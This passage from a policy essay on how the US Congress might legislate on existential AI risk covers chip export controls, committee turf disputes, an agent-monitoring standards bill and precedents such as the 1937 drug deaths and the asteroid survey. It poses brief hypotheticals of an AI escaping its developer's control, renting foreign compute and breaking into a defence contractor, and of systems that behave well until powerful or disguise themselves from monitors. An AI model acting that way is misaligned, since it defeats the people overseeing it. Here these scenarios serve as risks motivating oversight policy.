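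An administration can also loosen export controls, including its own. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By the formula above, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Congress could make the controls more durable, and in early December it was still weighing stricter ones for the NDAA, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

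The politics were also favourable, because the controls put a foreign rival at a disadvantage and most of the direct cost falls on a few companies. The controls do nothing to stop an American laboratory from losing control of a model, so their success does not show that Washington would accept a similar limit on its own developers. For someone who fears extinction, slowing China helps only if American companies use the extra time to make their systems safer. However, a record of who owns the most powerful chips would help anyone trying to verify a later agreement between the two countries.

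The chip dispute has also given Democratic leaders a specific target. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called on lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). In November, after Nvidia reinstated Huang following a scandal over his personal conduct, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. Democrats will have the power to subpoena from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). The scandal explains some of the difference in tone between Jeffries's two statements, but in the Nvidia case Democrats also have a specific company and cabinet secretary to investigate, and documents to demand.

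### A committee for the whole subject

Existential arguments can be harder to act on because Senate committees divide responsibility for AI. If an AI model escaped its developer's control, rented computing power in a foreign data centre and broke into a defence contractor, three committees could each hold a hearing on part of the incident. Commerce oversees the department that tests frontier models, Banking handles chip exports, and Armed Services would want to question the contractor. None of the three is responsible for the largest question, which is whether anyone should be building such models.

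The House has tried to coordinate before. In early 2024, seemingly every committee was studying AI within its own remit, according to *House Leadership Launches Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a notice from the Computing Research Association (CRA). Party leaders appointed 24 members, half from each party, to a task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) notes that the group's December report supported regulating sector by sector and in small steps. That approach suits AI in banking or medicine, where a regulator already knows the business, but it leaves out dangers that come from the model itself, whatever the customer uses it for.

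Rivalry between committees is slowing legislation, according to a New York Times report cited by Faisal (2026) in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. Faisal also reports that Gallego's select committee would have subpoena power over executives, including their communications and finances. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico has also called for a dedicated panel to coordinate policy, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress prefers a panel drawn from both chambers because of automated AI research, which is the part of the existential argument that fits worst into the present committee system.

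The most important detail of an AI panel is whether it could write bills. In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on global warming over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. To settle the dispute, the House let the new committee hold hearings and investigate but not write legislation. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce, and the Senate did not pass it. An AI panel with the same limits could question executives and gather evidence, but it would still have to persuade other committees to act. A panel that could write bills could move faster, but existing chairs would resist it partly for that reason.

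Lawmakers quarrel over access even when a subject has an established committee. In late November, Republicans left the House Intelligence Committee out of a briefing with Jensen Huang, and Democrats said they had no part in the decision, according to *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

A dedicated panel could also give other lawmakers a reason not to learn about AI. The anonymous Democrat who distrusts extreme predictions supports a panel partly because it "would be a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to learn the subject in depth when a panel could do the work. That makes sense for a busy office, but the whole House would still vote on any bill, and members who had left the subject to others would have little basis for judging it. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move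 quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits quickly in the next Congress. Hiring staff and agreeing on rules for a new panel would take up some of the time available.

### Whether difficulty is a reason to wait

None of the eight tests measures how likely a danger is. An asteroid on course for Earth would be just as real if nobody had a rocket to deflect it. A policymaker who concludes that a risk is not serious because they cannot do anything about it makes a reasoning mistake, though an understandable one, since it is unpleasant to worry about something one cannot control.

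Legislators have limited time, so they may do more good by working on problems they can solve. That principle is sound, but applying it means comparing the size of the benefit as well as the chance of success. Suppose a law would lower the probability of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. Britain has about 69 million people, so the law would save an expected 6,900 British lives. If one MP's work raised the chance of passing it by one in a thousand, that MP would save about seven lives in expectation, which compares well with most of what a backbencher achieves in a year.

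However, the MP would never know whether those lives had been saved. Constituents notice a new bus, but the seven lives are an expected value, calculated from probabilities that nobody can check. The parliamentarian who asked what one person could do would find this a good answer only if they already trusted the numbers.

Advocates can make vague requests more concrete. After the parliamentarian's interruption, García Martínez began to mention practical next steps earlier in her briefings. She also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and compromise on the rest.

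A bill from Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, is an example of a definite request. Prior reports that it would direct the government's standards institute to write standards for AI agents on computer networks. Under these standards, an organisation should be able to identify each agent, verify where it came from, monitor it in real time and cut it off. The bill responds to a fear about loss of control by giving a named agency a task it knows how to do.

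It would also do much less than the feared danger seems to require. Such standards might have helped Hugging Face spot the intruders in July, but they would hardly restrain a superintelligence that could disguise itself. Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further. Besides its ban and pause, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). That request is specific, but its difficulties are the cost, the rivals and the definition of what it bans, so clearer drafting would solve only part of the problem. Advocates often have to choose between a request that officials can carry out now and one that matches the danger they describe.

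Incidents can change what officials are able to do. Obernolte called the hacking cases "warning shots" and said he feared a "Chernobyl moment" that hurt people. American drug law changed after such a moment. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was safe, and more than 100 people died. Reformers already had an agency to enforce a stronger law and a bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths won them the votes they needed, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

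That history supports writing AI legislation before a disaster, even if it has no chance of passing yet. It is less reassuring about extinction, because the country survived the first poisoned medicine and could learn from it. Waiting for an incident works only if a smaller failure comes first and people recognise it. The hacking cases fit that pattern, but a system that behaved well until it was powerful would give no earlier warning.

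Legislatures do sometimes act before a disaster happens. In September 1957, Congress passed a law on compensation for nuclear accidents, three months before the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear power station started up. The industry wanted the law because private insurers would not cover the whole risk and companies would not build without cover. Landsman's remark that AI companies want regulation is therefore some reason to think legislators could act early on AI, though they would need to ask, as Knott did, what the companies expect to gain.

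The danger from asteroids is closer in scale to existential risk from AI. In 2005, Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years, although no asteroid had destroyed a city in recorded history. Congress could set a numerical target, assign it to an agency and check progress every year. NASA had found fewer than half of the objects by the deadline, and the target made the shortfall easy to measure.

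Asteroids are easier to legislate on than AI because no industry lobbies against searching for them, and finding them does not come at a rival's expense. Astronomers can also calculate an orbit decades ahead, while AI researchers cannot predict what the next model will do. But the asteroid law funded a search before Congress had to decide how likely an impact was or how to stop one. An AI law could similarly begin by requiring companies to let government evaluators measure how much of their research AI is doing.
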